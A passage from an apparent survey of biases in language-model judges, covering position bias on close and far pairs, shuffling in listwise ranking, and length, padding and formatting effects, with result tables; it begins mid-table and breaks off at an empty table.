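| CLEAR: Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 99% | 0.83 |
| ASAP 2.0: GPT-5.4-nano | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 21% | 0.68 |
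| ASAP 2.0: GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 3% | 0.67 |
| ASAP 2.0: Ministral-3-3B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 2% | 0.73 |
| ASAP 2.0: Ministral-3-14B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 2% | 0.69 |
| ASAP 2.0: Gemma-3-4B | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.67 |
| ASAP 2.0: Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.74 |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs than on close pairs, and overall consistency was a poor guide to ranking quality. On CLEAR, the two GPT judges changed their verdicts about equally often when the order was swapped, but the mini model's ranking was much closer to the teachers'. On ASAP 2.0, the nano model was significantly more consistent, yet the two ranked the essays equally well. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 9% of the close CLEAR pairs, and on the rest it always chose the text shown first. Its ranking was still not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano's,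 because it judged enough of the far pairs correctly.

The direction of the bias also depended on the corpus. When swapping the answers changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favored the first slot 97% of the time on CLEAR but only 3% of the time on ASAP 2.0. Both Ministral judges showed the same reversal. The two corpora used different prompts as well as different texts, so the cause is unclear.

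Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with the match to the human ranking. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs, 0.25 for consistency on close pairs and 0.13 for the first slot's share of flips. Only the far-pair correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also holds within each corpus, at about 0.8 on CLEAR and 0.99 on ASAP 2.0 when computed from the table.

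The correlation of 0.56 rests on only twelve points from six judges, so its failure to reach significance doesn't show that overall consistency is useless. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that they could miss moderate effects, but argue that such a weak signal is too noisy for choosing a judge. They deliberately chose small models because larger ones come near the ceiling on these corpora. The result has not been tested on the strongest judges or on chatbot answers.

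In 28% of the essay pairs, both essays have the same human score, though they may still differ in quality. Brocai and Becker repeated the analysis without these pairs and found the same pattern.

They also checked groups of three texts for contradictions. They found no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In most contradictions, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This can be reasonable when two small differences add up to one large enough to notice. Because the researchers counted a flip as a tie, the rate of these contradictions closely tracked the flip rate (correlation 0.93) and added little information.

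### A measure of difficulty that gives a different result

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no such regular pattern in machine translation. Seven judges compared pairs of English-to-Chinese and Russian-to-Chinese translations for faithfulness, fluency and consistency of style. A pair counted as easy if all three human annotators agreed and as hard if only two did. The judges agreed with people less often on hard pairs, which suggests that the split captured difficulty. Yet position consistency was higher on the hard pairs in 20 of the 42 combinations of judge, criterion and language. QwQ-32B, for example, kept 60% of its faithfulness verdicts on easy pairs from English and 78% on hard ones. GPT-4o's consistency on fluency fell from 78% on easy pairs to 51% on hard ones.

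Gao and colleagues conclude that difficulty and position bias are partly separate problems. Alternatively, disagreement between annotators may be a poor measure of the quality gap. Three people can agree on which answer is better even when the gap is small, or disagree when it is large because they weigh errors differently. Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how closely annotator disagreement matches the quality gap.

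Allowing ties may also have hidden some order effects, as it can in tests with identical answers. A judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash called 65% of its faithfulness comparisons ties, while Qwen2.5-72B called 53% ties. In the version of the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a tie is a third option alongside the two answers and is most likely when they are equally good.

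### Confidence as a sign of a close call

The probabilities from typed decision models show how close the judge estimated a pair to be. With β = 0.5, swapping the two answers changes the log-odds by 1. If the judge prefers the first answer with a probability of 0.6, moving that answer to second place lowers its probability to 0.36 and flips the verdict. A starting probability of 0.9 drops only to 0.77, so the verdict stands.

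The measurements are consistent with this. Lukassen and colleagues pooled all their cue tests except those for emotional tone and for a citation on the better answer, two cues that overturn even confident verdicts. In the pooled tests, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each 0.1 increase in probability roughly halved the odds of a flip.

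*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares Jev with seventeen other judges, with the answers shown in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues report that reversing the order flipped 46% of the verdicts that Jev gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 it gave at 0.9 or above.

Confidence predicted flips less well for the small judges that Shaik and colleagues studied on 534 JudgeBench pairs. They measured confidence as the difference between the judge's internal scores for the two verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and only 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. A simple classifier using the judge's internal activations just before the verdict did better for all four judges, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85.

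### Whether flips on close pairs matter

Brocai and Becker argue that the usual bias figures overstate the harm because they weight every pair equally. In the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers have a quality gap of Δ, the two possible outcomes of a comparison have probabilities σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ), whose logarithms differ by |Δ|. Reversing a verdict on a pair with a gap of 0.1 therefore barely changes how well the data fit a ranking, since one outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely as the other. With a gap of 3, the expected outcome is about 20 times as likely as the other, so a reversal is strong evidence of an error.

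They illustrate this with simulated judges that all pick the same winner as a simulated human in exactly 60% of comparisons and differ only in where their errors fall. As errors move from close pairs to far ones, the judges' ranking matches the true ranking much less closely, although agreement with the human stays at 60%. A judge that prefers the longer text in near-ties but gets the clear cases right will thus produce a better ranking than one that gets near-ties right but makes errors in clear cases. The difference shrinks when the judges agree with people more often, or when they choose at random on close pairs instead of favoring the wrong answer.

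The argument depends on a balanced order. Brocai and Becker showed every pair in both orders, so a verdict that flipped with the order counted as a tie. Suppose instead that a benchmark always shows model X first, and that X and its rival are equally good. A judge with β = 0.5 gives X 62% of the wins, a lead of about 87 points on the Elo scale used in chess and on many chatbot leaderboards.

Showing each pair in both orders removes the false lead but does not make the judge any better at separating close models. If X is better by 0.2, an unbiased judge would give it 55% of the wins. The biased judge gives it 67% when it is shown first and 43% when it is shown second, which still averages 55%. A strongly biased judge loses far more information. Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 91% of close CLEAR pairs when the order was reversed, and its judgments on those pairs give no information about which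 text is better. Brocai and Becker note that this judge cannot order the middle of the ranking.

Position bias on close pairs matters most on leaderboards of near-equal models, where most of the comparisons that decide the ranking are close. Brocai and Becker acknowledge this and expect close pairs to become more important as judges improve and tasks get harder. Their argument holds for sorting texts or systems of clearly different quality, if the answer order is balanced. When the question is which of two leading models is ahead, the flip rate on close pairs shows how much of the needed evidence the judge fails to provide.

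In preference training, the two answers often come from the same model, so they are close in quality. Each verdict also becomes a label or a reward, whereas a ranking averages over many verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues make this point in reply to Brocai and Becker, saying that every flipped verdict matters when a single verdict serves as a reward or decides whether to keep an item. Shuffling the order turns the bias into noise in the training labels, which is less harmful than a consistent bias but still makes individual labels wrong.

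A judge can also rate two answers as close in quality when they are not. In each JudgeBench pair, one answer is correct and the other is not, yet the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested reversed their verdicts on 31–50% of pairs when the order was swapped. With the answers in their original order, the verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the stable pairs and 47–51% of those that flipped. When a verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the verdict doesn't show which answer is correct. In checking mathematics or code, such a flip is a failure of the judge, even if the judge rated the answers as close.

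Brocai and Becker recommend that benchmark developers collect human rankings of items where possible, so that they can report consistency separately for pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. They found no dataset with such rankings for question answering or chatbot leaderboards.

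## Shuffling the list when a judge ranks many candidates

In listwise ranking, a judge orders several candidates or names the best in a single prompt. Comparing ten answers in pairs, in both orders, would instead take 90 prompts. Much of the evidence on listwise ranking comes from search and recommendation, where a fast program fetches perhaps 100 passages or films and a language model reorders them. Deciding which passage is relevant differs from deciding which answer is better, so results from search may not carry over to answers.

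Two answers have only two possible orders, but ten candidates have 3,628,800. Swapping two answers changes only their order, while shuffling a longer list also changes each candidate's neighbours. This can matter because an average answer may look better after a poor one than after an excellent one. If the operator splits a long list over several prompts, shuffling also changes which candidates share a prompt. Length adds another problem, because language models often make less use of text in the middle of a long prompt than of text at its start or end.

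### Measuring the effect of a shuffle

The researcher sends the same candidates in many random orders and checks where each one finishes. One measure is top-k exposure, the chance that a candidate finishes in the top k when it starts in a given slot:

E_k(p) = P(candidate finishes in the top k | it starts in slot p).

A slot's exposure is how often the candidate shown there is ranked in the top k. When K candidates are in random order, an unbiased judge gives every slot an exposure of k/K, which is 30% for the top three of ten. The ten exposures always add up to 300%, so if the first slot has 48%, the other nine average 28%.

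Exposure is an average and can hide instability. A judge that ranked ten candidates by lot would also give each slot 30%. Researchers therefore compare the rankings themselves, using Kendall's τ. If two rankings put C pairs of candidates in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Ten candidates form 45 pairs. If two rankings order 9 of them differently, Kendall's τ is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2, here 20%. For a list of two shown in both orders, this share is the flip rate.

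### Lists of answers

Shi and colleagues extended their swap test to lists of three MT-Bench answers. They used three of the six possible orders, so each answer appeared in each position once, and asked four judges from 2024 or earlier to pick the best answer. Position consistency fell from 0.82 on pairs to 0.67 on lists for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, from 0.62 to 0.55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

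Part of the drop comes from how consistency is measured. To count as consistent, a judge must name the same winner in three prompts instead of two, which a judge choosing at random would do for one list in nine, compared with one pair in two. The lists also contained different models from the pairs. Three of the four judges appeared to favour later slots, but the researchers counted both the second and third slots as "later", so a judge with no favourite slot would tend to give the same result.

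Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers at once. One prompt asked for the ranking directly. Another asked for a verdict on every pair and then the ranking, all in one reply, which let the researchers score the pair verdicts separately. They measured position bias as the correlation between how far apart two answers were in the prompt and which one the judge preferred. The table shows the size of this bias, with 0 meaning none, and the share of pairs on which GPT-4o matched the reference labels.

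| Method | Bias: Nectar | Bias: RM-Bench | Bias: MT-Bench | Accuracy: Nectar | Accuracy: RM-Bench | Accuracy: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking directly | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.056 | 86.1% | 69.9% | 86.8% |
| Ranking after the pair verdicts | 0.092 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 82.2% | 62.4% | 83.7% |
| Pair verdicts alone | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.033 | 80.4% | 62.1% | 80.8% |

Direct ranking was both the most biased and the most accurate method. GPT-4o favoured earlier answers with every method, though the correlations are small. They measure only a steady preference for earlier or later positions, so they would not detect a judge that neglects the middle of the list. The Nectar accuracy is partly circular because the labels came from GPT-4o's own verdicts on separate pairs, but the MT-Bench labels came from people. On MT-Bench, separate pairwise prompts in both orders reached 85.6–87.3% accuracy,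 depending on the set-up, so a single direct ranking of six answers did about as well as 30 separate prompts.

### Lists of films, books and passages

Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, tested three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary recommender picked 15, 25 or 50 films or books for each user, and each model ranked every list 20 times, with the items randomly shuffled each time. The researchers read the rankings from the models' probabilities, so an identical prompt always gave the same ranking and only the order of the items in the prompt could change it.

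With 25 candidates, the average τ between the rankings from two shuffles ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so 15–21% of pairs switched order. An unbiased model would give each slot a top-five exposure of 20%. On the film lists, Llama gave later slots more exposure than early ones at all three lengths.

Bito and colleagues also divided the slots into regions, such as the head, middle and tail of the list. For each pair of candidates, they calculated how often one beat the other in each combination of regions, then subtracted the lowest rate from the highest. The average difference was 0.39–0.54, but this probably overstates the effect of position. Three regions make nine combinations, so 20 shuffles provide only about two observations of each, and a single reversal, whatever its cause, can produce a large difference.

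Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that grade every candidate in a shared prompt from 0 to 3. They wanted to know how often a shuffle changes the decision that follows from the grades. They used ten random orders on three tasks:

- Passage search: the model graded 100 retrieved passages in five prompts of 20, and a threshold decided which passages to keep.
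- Question answering: the model graded ten passages, and a second model answered the question from the best five.
- Answer ranking: the model graded four to eight answers to one question, and the grades determined which answer would be "preferred" and which "rejected" in a training example.

The table compares the main model, Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.4 and two remedies. Overlap between two orders is the number of passages kept under both, divided by the number kept under either.

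| Judge | Passages: pairs that trade places | Passages: overlap of kept sets | Questions: reader's answer changes | Answers: pairs that trade places | Answers: training example changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 29.8% | 0.44 | 22.1% | 34.5% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, average of ten shuffles | 18.0% | 0.71 | 15.7% | 18.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, retrained for consistency | 8.3% | 0.84 | 12.5% | 20.1% | 66.1% |
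| GPT-5.4 | – | 0.71 | 9.4% | – | 48.9% |

When the released Qwen3-4B graded the same answers in two shuffled orders, the resulting training examples, each a pair of preferred and rejected answers, differed 88% of the time. Random grades would produce different pairs about 96% of the time, since four answers allow 12 possible pairs and eight allow 56. A different pair isn't always worse, because a question can have several good answers. But on 65% of questions, the order determined whether the top-ranked answer was right.

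GPT-5.4 was more stable, but its result depends on how the operator breaks ties. It gave both candidates the same grade in nearly half of all pairs, and Frohmann and colleagues broke these ties with a rule that ignores prompt order. An ordinary stable sort raises the share of changed training examples from 49% to 85%, because it leaves tied candidates in the order they arrived and so adds an order effect of its own. In a small check, GPT-5.4 also changed about 4% of its grades when the researchers sent the same prompts again, so some of the instability is noise.

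A passage's score seems to depend more on the other passages in the prompt than on its own slot. Frohmann and colleagues split the variation in each passage's score into a part explained by its slot, a part explained by which of the five prompts it landed in, and a remainder. The remainder, more than four fifths of the total, is consistent with an effect of the other passages in the prompt, though it may include other interactions. Passages in early slots scored slightly higher, and scores declined steadily down the list, with no dip in the middle. Part of this slot effect depended on the placeholder grade in the scoring template.

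In another test, the researchers removed one of the 100 passages and added a new one at the end. Although the other 99 passages stayed in the same relative order, the top ten among them changed for 75% of queries. Some of these changes may have happened because removing a passage moved later ones up one slot or into a different prompt.

### Averaging over several orders

An operator can send the judge the same list in several random orders and average each candidate's scores or ranks. If the order adds a random amount to each score, averaging over n independent shuffles divides the standard deviation of that amount by √n, so ten shuffles reduce it to about a third.

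The choice of orders matters too. Rotating a ten-item list, by moving the first candidate to the end each time, places every candidate in every slot once over ten prompts. But it barely changes the neighbours, since candidate B directly follows candidate A in nine of those prompts. Random shuffles vary the neighbours but do not balance the slots exactly. A balanced Latin square also takes ten prompts, and it puts every candidate once in each slot and once directly after every other candidate. It covers only ten of the 3.6 million possible orders, so it cannot balance the order of groups of three or more candidates.

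Averaging ten shuffles took ten times the compute and made Qwen3-4B much more stable on all three tasks, but the chosen training example still changed 64% of the time. Averaging also improved the passage ranking from 0.370 to 0.465 on nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a ranking orders its top ten.

Bito and colleagues compared three remedies on lists of 25 films or books. The ranges cover their three models and two datasets.

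| Method | Prompts per list | Pairs that trade places |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no correction | 1 | 15–21% |
| Combine three shuffled rankings | 3 | 10–14% |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 8–12% |
| Correct for each slot's measured advantage | Up to 10, plus calibration | 44–47% |

Correcting for the slots placed a relevant film or book in the top five most often for every model and dataset. It also flattened the exposure curve in the one setting the researchers plotted. But its complete rankings were close to unrelated from one shuffle to the next. This may be because the method updates its estimates using only the slot of the top-ranked candidate, which gives little information about the order of the other 24. Calibration also takes 18,750 prompts, based on 150 trial lists with one relevant item each, 25 slots and five repetitions.

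### Pairs, windows and single grades

Judging candidates in pairs instead of in one list removes the effect of changing neighbours. Position bias remains within each pair, but the operator can reduce it by showing both orders. Pairs need many more prompts than a list, and the verdicts may contradict one another in ways that rule out a ranking. In sets of three MT-Bench answers, Wang, Zhang and Choi found contradictions in 0.3–2.6% of cases for GPT-4o and 2–23% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the prompt and on how they combined the two orders. A sorting algorithm that skips some pairs assumes such contradictions do not occur.

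Windows divide a long list over several prompts. Frohmann and colleagues show that when a presorted list is cut into blocks, the first block holds mostly strong passages and the last mostly weak ones, so the same grade means different things in different blocks. Assigning passages to the five prompts in turn raised nDCG@10 from 0.370 to 0.422 without extra computation, but the sets of passages kept were no more stable.

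Sliding windows avoid comparing grades across prompts. The judge ranks the last 20 of 100 candidates, then the window moves up ten places, so the judge ranks the ten best against the next ten. Nine prompts cover the list, but they must run one after another, and one sweep determines only the top ten. A strong candidate that starts at the bottom must finish in the top half of eight windows to reach the last one, and an unfavorable position in any of them can eliminate it.

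Training can remove much of the order effect without extra prompts at the time of use. Frohmann and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on scores that it had produced itself, showing it each group of candidates in two orders. The training minimised

(score in the first order − target score)² + λ × (variance of the score across the two orders),

averaged over the candidates, where λ sets the weight of consistency. With one prompt, the retrained model was more stable on passages and questions than the original averaged over ten shuffles. On answers, the ten shuffles remained slightly better. Five ways of training the model, including this one, differed by at most 0.010 in nDCG@10 on passages, yet the overlap of their kept sets ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. A developer who compared only ranking quality would therefore miss the difference. The consistency training also did not stop scores from changing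 when the researchers renamed the markers that label the candidates.

Grading each candidate in its own prompt removes both its position in a list and the other candidates beside it. When ranking passages, a model trained to do this scored 0.466 on nDCG@10, against 0.459 for the consistency-trained model with 20 passages per prompt, a difference within the margin of error. Grading passages together improved question answering by 0.043. When judging answers, grading them in a shared prompt helped most on mathematics and knowledge questions and hurt on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can notice subtle errors and ignore style.

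## Experiments that make one answer longer

Unlike swapping the order of two answers, making one longer changes its text. If the verdict then changes, the cause may be the extra length, something else in the rewrite, or a real gain or loss in quality. Researchers have used five designs to separate these causes: restating part of an answer in other words, padding the worse of two answers, padding the better one, comparing answers with expanded and shortened versions, and correlating differences in length with verdicts without changing the answers.

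### One question and four answers

Suppose a user asks which months have 30 days, and a researcher prepares four answers.

- Full: "April, June, September and November."
- Shortened: "April and June."
- Padded full: "The months with 30 days are April, June, September and November, so those four are the ones that have 30 days."
- Padded shortened: "The months with 30 days are April and June, so those two are the ones that have 30 days."

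The table shows how three invented judges would compare them. The length judge always picks the longer answer. The completeness judge counts the correct months and calls a tie if the counts match. The brevity judge picks the answer with less padding, and looks at the months only if the two answers are equally padded.

| Comparison | Design | Length judge | Completeness judge | Brevity judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
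| Full against shortened | Truncation | Full | Full | Full |
| Full against padded full | Expansion | Padded full | Tie | Full |
| Full against padded shortened | Padding on the worse answer | Padded shortened | Full | Full |
| Padded full against shortened | Padding on the better answer | Padded full | Padded full | Shortened |

All three judges prefer the full answer to the shortened one, so truncation cannot show why a judge chose it. Padding the worse answer reveals the length judge's bias but makes the brevity judge look perfect, and padding the better answer does the reverse. Expansion distinguishes all three if the judge may declare a tie. Without ties, the completeness judge has to pick one of two equally good answers, and it takes many pairs to show that it has no preference.

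Correlating length with verdicts on natural answers has the same weakness as truncation, because the longer answer often contains more.

### Judges that rewarded length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues expanded 23 answers by listing the same items twice. They counted a failure whenever the judge preferred the repetitive version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2. The sample is small, and GPT-4's two failures are compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 28%. Still, the difference between GPT-4 and the other two judges is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real.

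Saito, Wachi and colleagues (2023) compared judges with people in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, the judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did.

GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewards padding in the 2026 rerun of CALM, where the padding is subtler than a repeated list. The instruction was to add relevant but redundant phrases, with no new information and no change of style. The worse answer in each pair is about as long as the better one but less clear. In one item, a magazine costs half as much as a $4 book, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The worse answer works this out in slang, ending with "the pen's a dollar, dude", and the better one does so in three plain sentences.

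GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer in 86% of the pairs when neither answer was padded, 72% when only the worse one was padded, and 95% when only the better one was. A benchmark that padded only the better answers would therefore have made the judge look more accurate.

### Judges that punish padding

The five language model judges from 2026 do the opposite. The table shows how often each judge in the rerun picked the better answer.

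| Judge | No padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

Padding the worse answer changed at most 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 per 100 beyond chance, and all five of these judges met Lukassen and colleagues' criterion for a bias. GPT-4o did not meet it in either test.

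The two columns with padding are less contradictory than they look. Let Δ be the quality gap in log-odds, as in the model of position bias, and let γ be the constant that a judge adds for padding, positive if it rewards padding and negative if it punishes it. Then

P(better answer wins) = σ(Δ + γ) with padding on the better answer, and σ(Δ − γ) with padding on the worse one.

The median 2026 judge picks the better answer 97% of the time when neither answer is padded, so the quality gap Δ is about 3.5 in log-odds. A padding penalty of γ = −1.7 lowers the predicted rate to 86% when the better answer is padded and raises it to 99% when the worse one is. The observed medians are 85% and 98%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Δ is about 1.8, and a padding bonus of γ = 1 gives 94% and 69%, against the observed 95% and 72%. These fits to averages are rough because the quality gap varies between real pairs, but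 a single γ per judge accounts for most of the pattern.

The model also explains why the original CALM design did not detect the penalty. The worse answer loses 97% of the comparisons even without padding, so penalizing the padding can change almost no verdicts.

Whether the penalty is a bias depends on the padded texts. The prompt used to produce the pairs specified a better answer in "concise language", so padding removes part of what made that answer better. One padded version begins, "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." A reader might find this irritating, and might or might not still prefer it to the slang. Without a human check of the padded pairs, we can't tell how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

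Padding also tends to change different judges' verdicts on the same prompts. Where padding the better answer changed one 2026 language model judge's verdict, it also changed another's on 46% of prompts, compared with 10% of the rest. Some of the padded answers may really be worse than the answers they compete with, or those comparisons may be hard for any judge.

The judges are instructed not to favor answers for their length, but also to look for depth and detail. A judge that penalizes padding may be ignoring the warning about length, overcorrecting because of it, or treating wordiness as a lack of clarity. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it has no condition without the warning.

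### Expanded and shortened answers

Soumik tested each judge on both expansion and truncation pairs. The table gives the bias score on the expansion pairs under three prompts. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the complete answer to the shortened one under the minimal prompt.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and rubric, both orders | Prefers the complete answer |
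|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

On 50 pairs, Llama's score reflects a net difference of 22 verdicts and Claude's a net difference of 6. Chance alone could easily produce Claude's score, so the claim that Claude prefers concise answers has little support. Chance could perhaps also produce Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, so the evidence of a length preference is solid only for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

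One passage of the paper contradicts these figures. At the start of the results, Soumik writes that the score on expansion pairs is negative for all the models, but his table, abstract and conclusion give positive scores for three of the five. The passage seems to be left over from an earlier version. The earlier calculation treated the intended expansion as the longer answer, although in 16 of the 50 pairs it was shorter than the original. The revised scores use actual length, but they still include those 16 pairs, in which the longer answer is the original rather than a version with filler added.

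The truncation pairs do not rule out length as the sole cause of the preferences that Llama and both Gemini models show on expansion pairs. These judges prefer both the expanded and the complete answer, as Soumik predicts a judge that considers only length would. He nevertheless argues that length alone cannot explain the preferences on expansion pairs, because every judge recognises the complete answer. The truncation pairs are more useful for Claude, because they show that it does not simply pick the shorter answer. The complete answer always comes first in these pairs, so a judge that favoured the first slot would also pass, although the same judges showed almost no preference for a slot on identical answers.

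The direction of the bias can change with the prompt. GPT-4o had no preference under the minimal prompt and a moderate preference for longer answers when it had to reason first. Claude's score also rose, but the increase was barely large enough to detect with 50 pairs. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined prompt's rubric could have the same effect, since its five criteria include completeness and reasoning depth.

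### Length and verdicts in natural answers

Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for all but three. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value (0.0103) and MiniMax M2.7 the lowest (0.0004). They conclude that length affects judges much less than it did in 2023, and recommend that people who validate judges stop giving it priority under standard pairwise prompts. They add that they used one prompt and one measure, so their result does not show that length bias has disappeared in general. Their benchmarks contain only English text, so the result does not cover other languages, images or speech.

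A correlation near zero does not show that a judge is neutral about length. Suppose that in 100 pairs of unequal length, the longer answer is better in 60. An unbiased judge that always recognises the better answer would pick the longer one 60 times and show a positive correlation. A judge with a slight aversion to length could pick it 50 times and show no correlation. Norman and colleagues do not report the same correlation for the human labels, which is needed to tell these judges apart. Human readers may also prefer longer or shorter answers, so even that comparison would show only whether judges differ from people.

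A correlation also describes only the overall trend. It could be zero for a judge that prefers longer answers to essay questions and shorter ones to arithmetic questions, or for a judge that rewards length up to a point and then penalizes it.

The published values are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation 0.01 to 0.02 away from zero, even if length had no influence. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their values should lie close together, but 21 values this near to zero are still hard to explain. One possible cause is how the calculation combines the two orders in which each judge saw a pair. If it records the verdict by slot but keeps the difference in length from the original order, the two verdicts cancel out when a judge picks the same answer both times, and any preference for length vanishes from the result. The published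 definition does not rule this out, and someone would have to recompute the values from the raw verdicts to check.

### Why the results differ

Five judges appear both in Soumik's experiment and in the audit by Norman and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B has the strongest preference for expanded answers (+0.44) and a correlation of 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which has either no preference or the opposite one, has a higher correlation of 0.0035. The judges most sensitive to length therefore differ between the two measures.

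The quality gap between the two answers explains part of the disagreement, as it does for position bias. The gap is close to zero in an expansion pair and large in the padded CALM pairs. A judge with γ = 0.4 would pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a bias score of +0.20 if there are no ties. In a comparison that the same judge gets right 97% of the time, padding the worse answer would lower its accuracy by only about 1.4 points.

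The added text also differs. The expanded answers in Soumik's pairs contain detail and elaboration, which some readers may find useful even without new facts, while the padding in CALM is deliberately redundant. A judge could reasonably reward the elaboration and penalize the redundancy. The prompts also influence the judge differently, since Soumik's minimal prompt asks only for a verdict with reasoning, and CALM's warns against length.

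The age of the judges explains some of the remaining differences. Soumik's judges all date from 2024 and 2025, while the judges that penalize padding most are from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding on the same prompts on which the 2026 judges penalized it, so the difference cannot come from the test. But the only other judge in the older group, GPT-4o, is close to neutral in all three studies. It scored −0.04 on expansion pairs and 0.0031 in the correlation, and padding changed 2 to 4 of its verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Two older judges are too few to tell whether the preference for longer answers weakened gradually, or when judges started to penalize padding.

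None of the three studies ran the expansion pairs on the 2026 judges. The padding results suggest that those judges would prefer the shorter version, at least if the expansion were redundant. They do not show which of two natural answers of different lengths the judges would prefer, since the extra text in the longer one may be worth reading.

### Reward models and typed decision models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favour longer answers, and that when developers trained language models on such rewards, much of the increase in reward came from answers growing longer. These reward models predate the recent change in judges. Lukassen and colleagues did not include reward models in their rerun, so the penalty they found in newer language model judges may not apply to reward models.

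The eight typed decision models in the rerun did not all respond to padding in the same way. Padding the better answer made D1, Jev and Kev less likely to choose it, changing 14, 9 and 9 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Clef Flash favored padded answers, so its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 97% when the better one was. The other four models showed no clear bias by the rerun's criterion, though Solar Decide's verdicts vary so much by chance that a small effect would be hard to see.

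Padding can also change the judges' probabilities without changing their verdicts. Padding the better answer lowered the probability that Jev gave it by 0.16 on average. Across all eight models, when padding the better answer left the verdict unchanged, the probability of that answer still moved by more than 0.10 in 21% of cases.

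## Experiments that change formatting or emotional tone and keep the content

To test for style bias, a researcher can write one answer in two styles and have the judge compare them, or change the style of one answer in an existing pair and see whether the verdict changes. The content should stay the same in both tests, which is harder to ensure than when padding an answer because a change of style can affect every sentence.

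### Making a style pair

Suppose a user asks how to soft-boil an egg. A prose answer might read, "Lower the egg into boiling water, since timing from cold water is unreliable. After six minutes, cool it under the tap so that it stops cooking." A markdown version might number the steps under a heading: lower the egg into boiling water, wait six minutes, cool it under the tap. The list is easier to follow while cooking, but it omits the reasons for starting with boiling water and for cooling the egg. A writer could restore them, but the numbering would still make the order of the steps clearer than the prose does.

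Emotional tone is harder to change than formatting while keeping the content the same, because emotion implies something about the situation. A fearful answer that begs the user to be careful suggests a danger that the original doesn't mention, and an angry one may insult the user.

Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answers and tell it to keep the content. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, add formatting, emotion or another cue to answers from human-rated pairs, and discard a pair if a strong verifier model finds that the change has reversed which answer is better. This removes rewrites that damaged an answer. But a verifier with the same bias as the judges would also discard valid pairs, and the test would then understate the bias. To separate bias from plain error, Zhou and colleagues count only cases in which the judge was right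 before the change.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs of answers, each with one version in markdown and one in plain prose. The pairs cover ten questions from each of five areas, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows the bias score under the minimal prompt, where a positive score means the judge preferred markdown.

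| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
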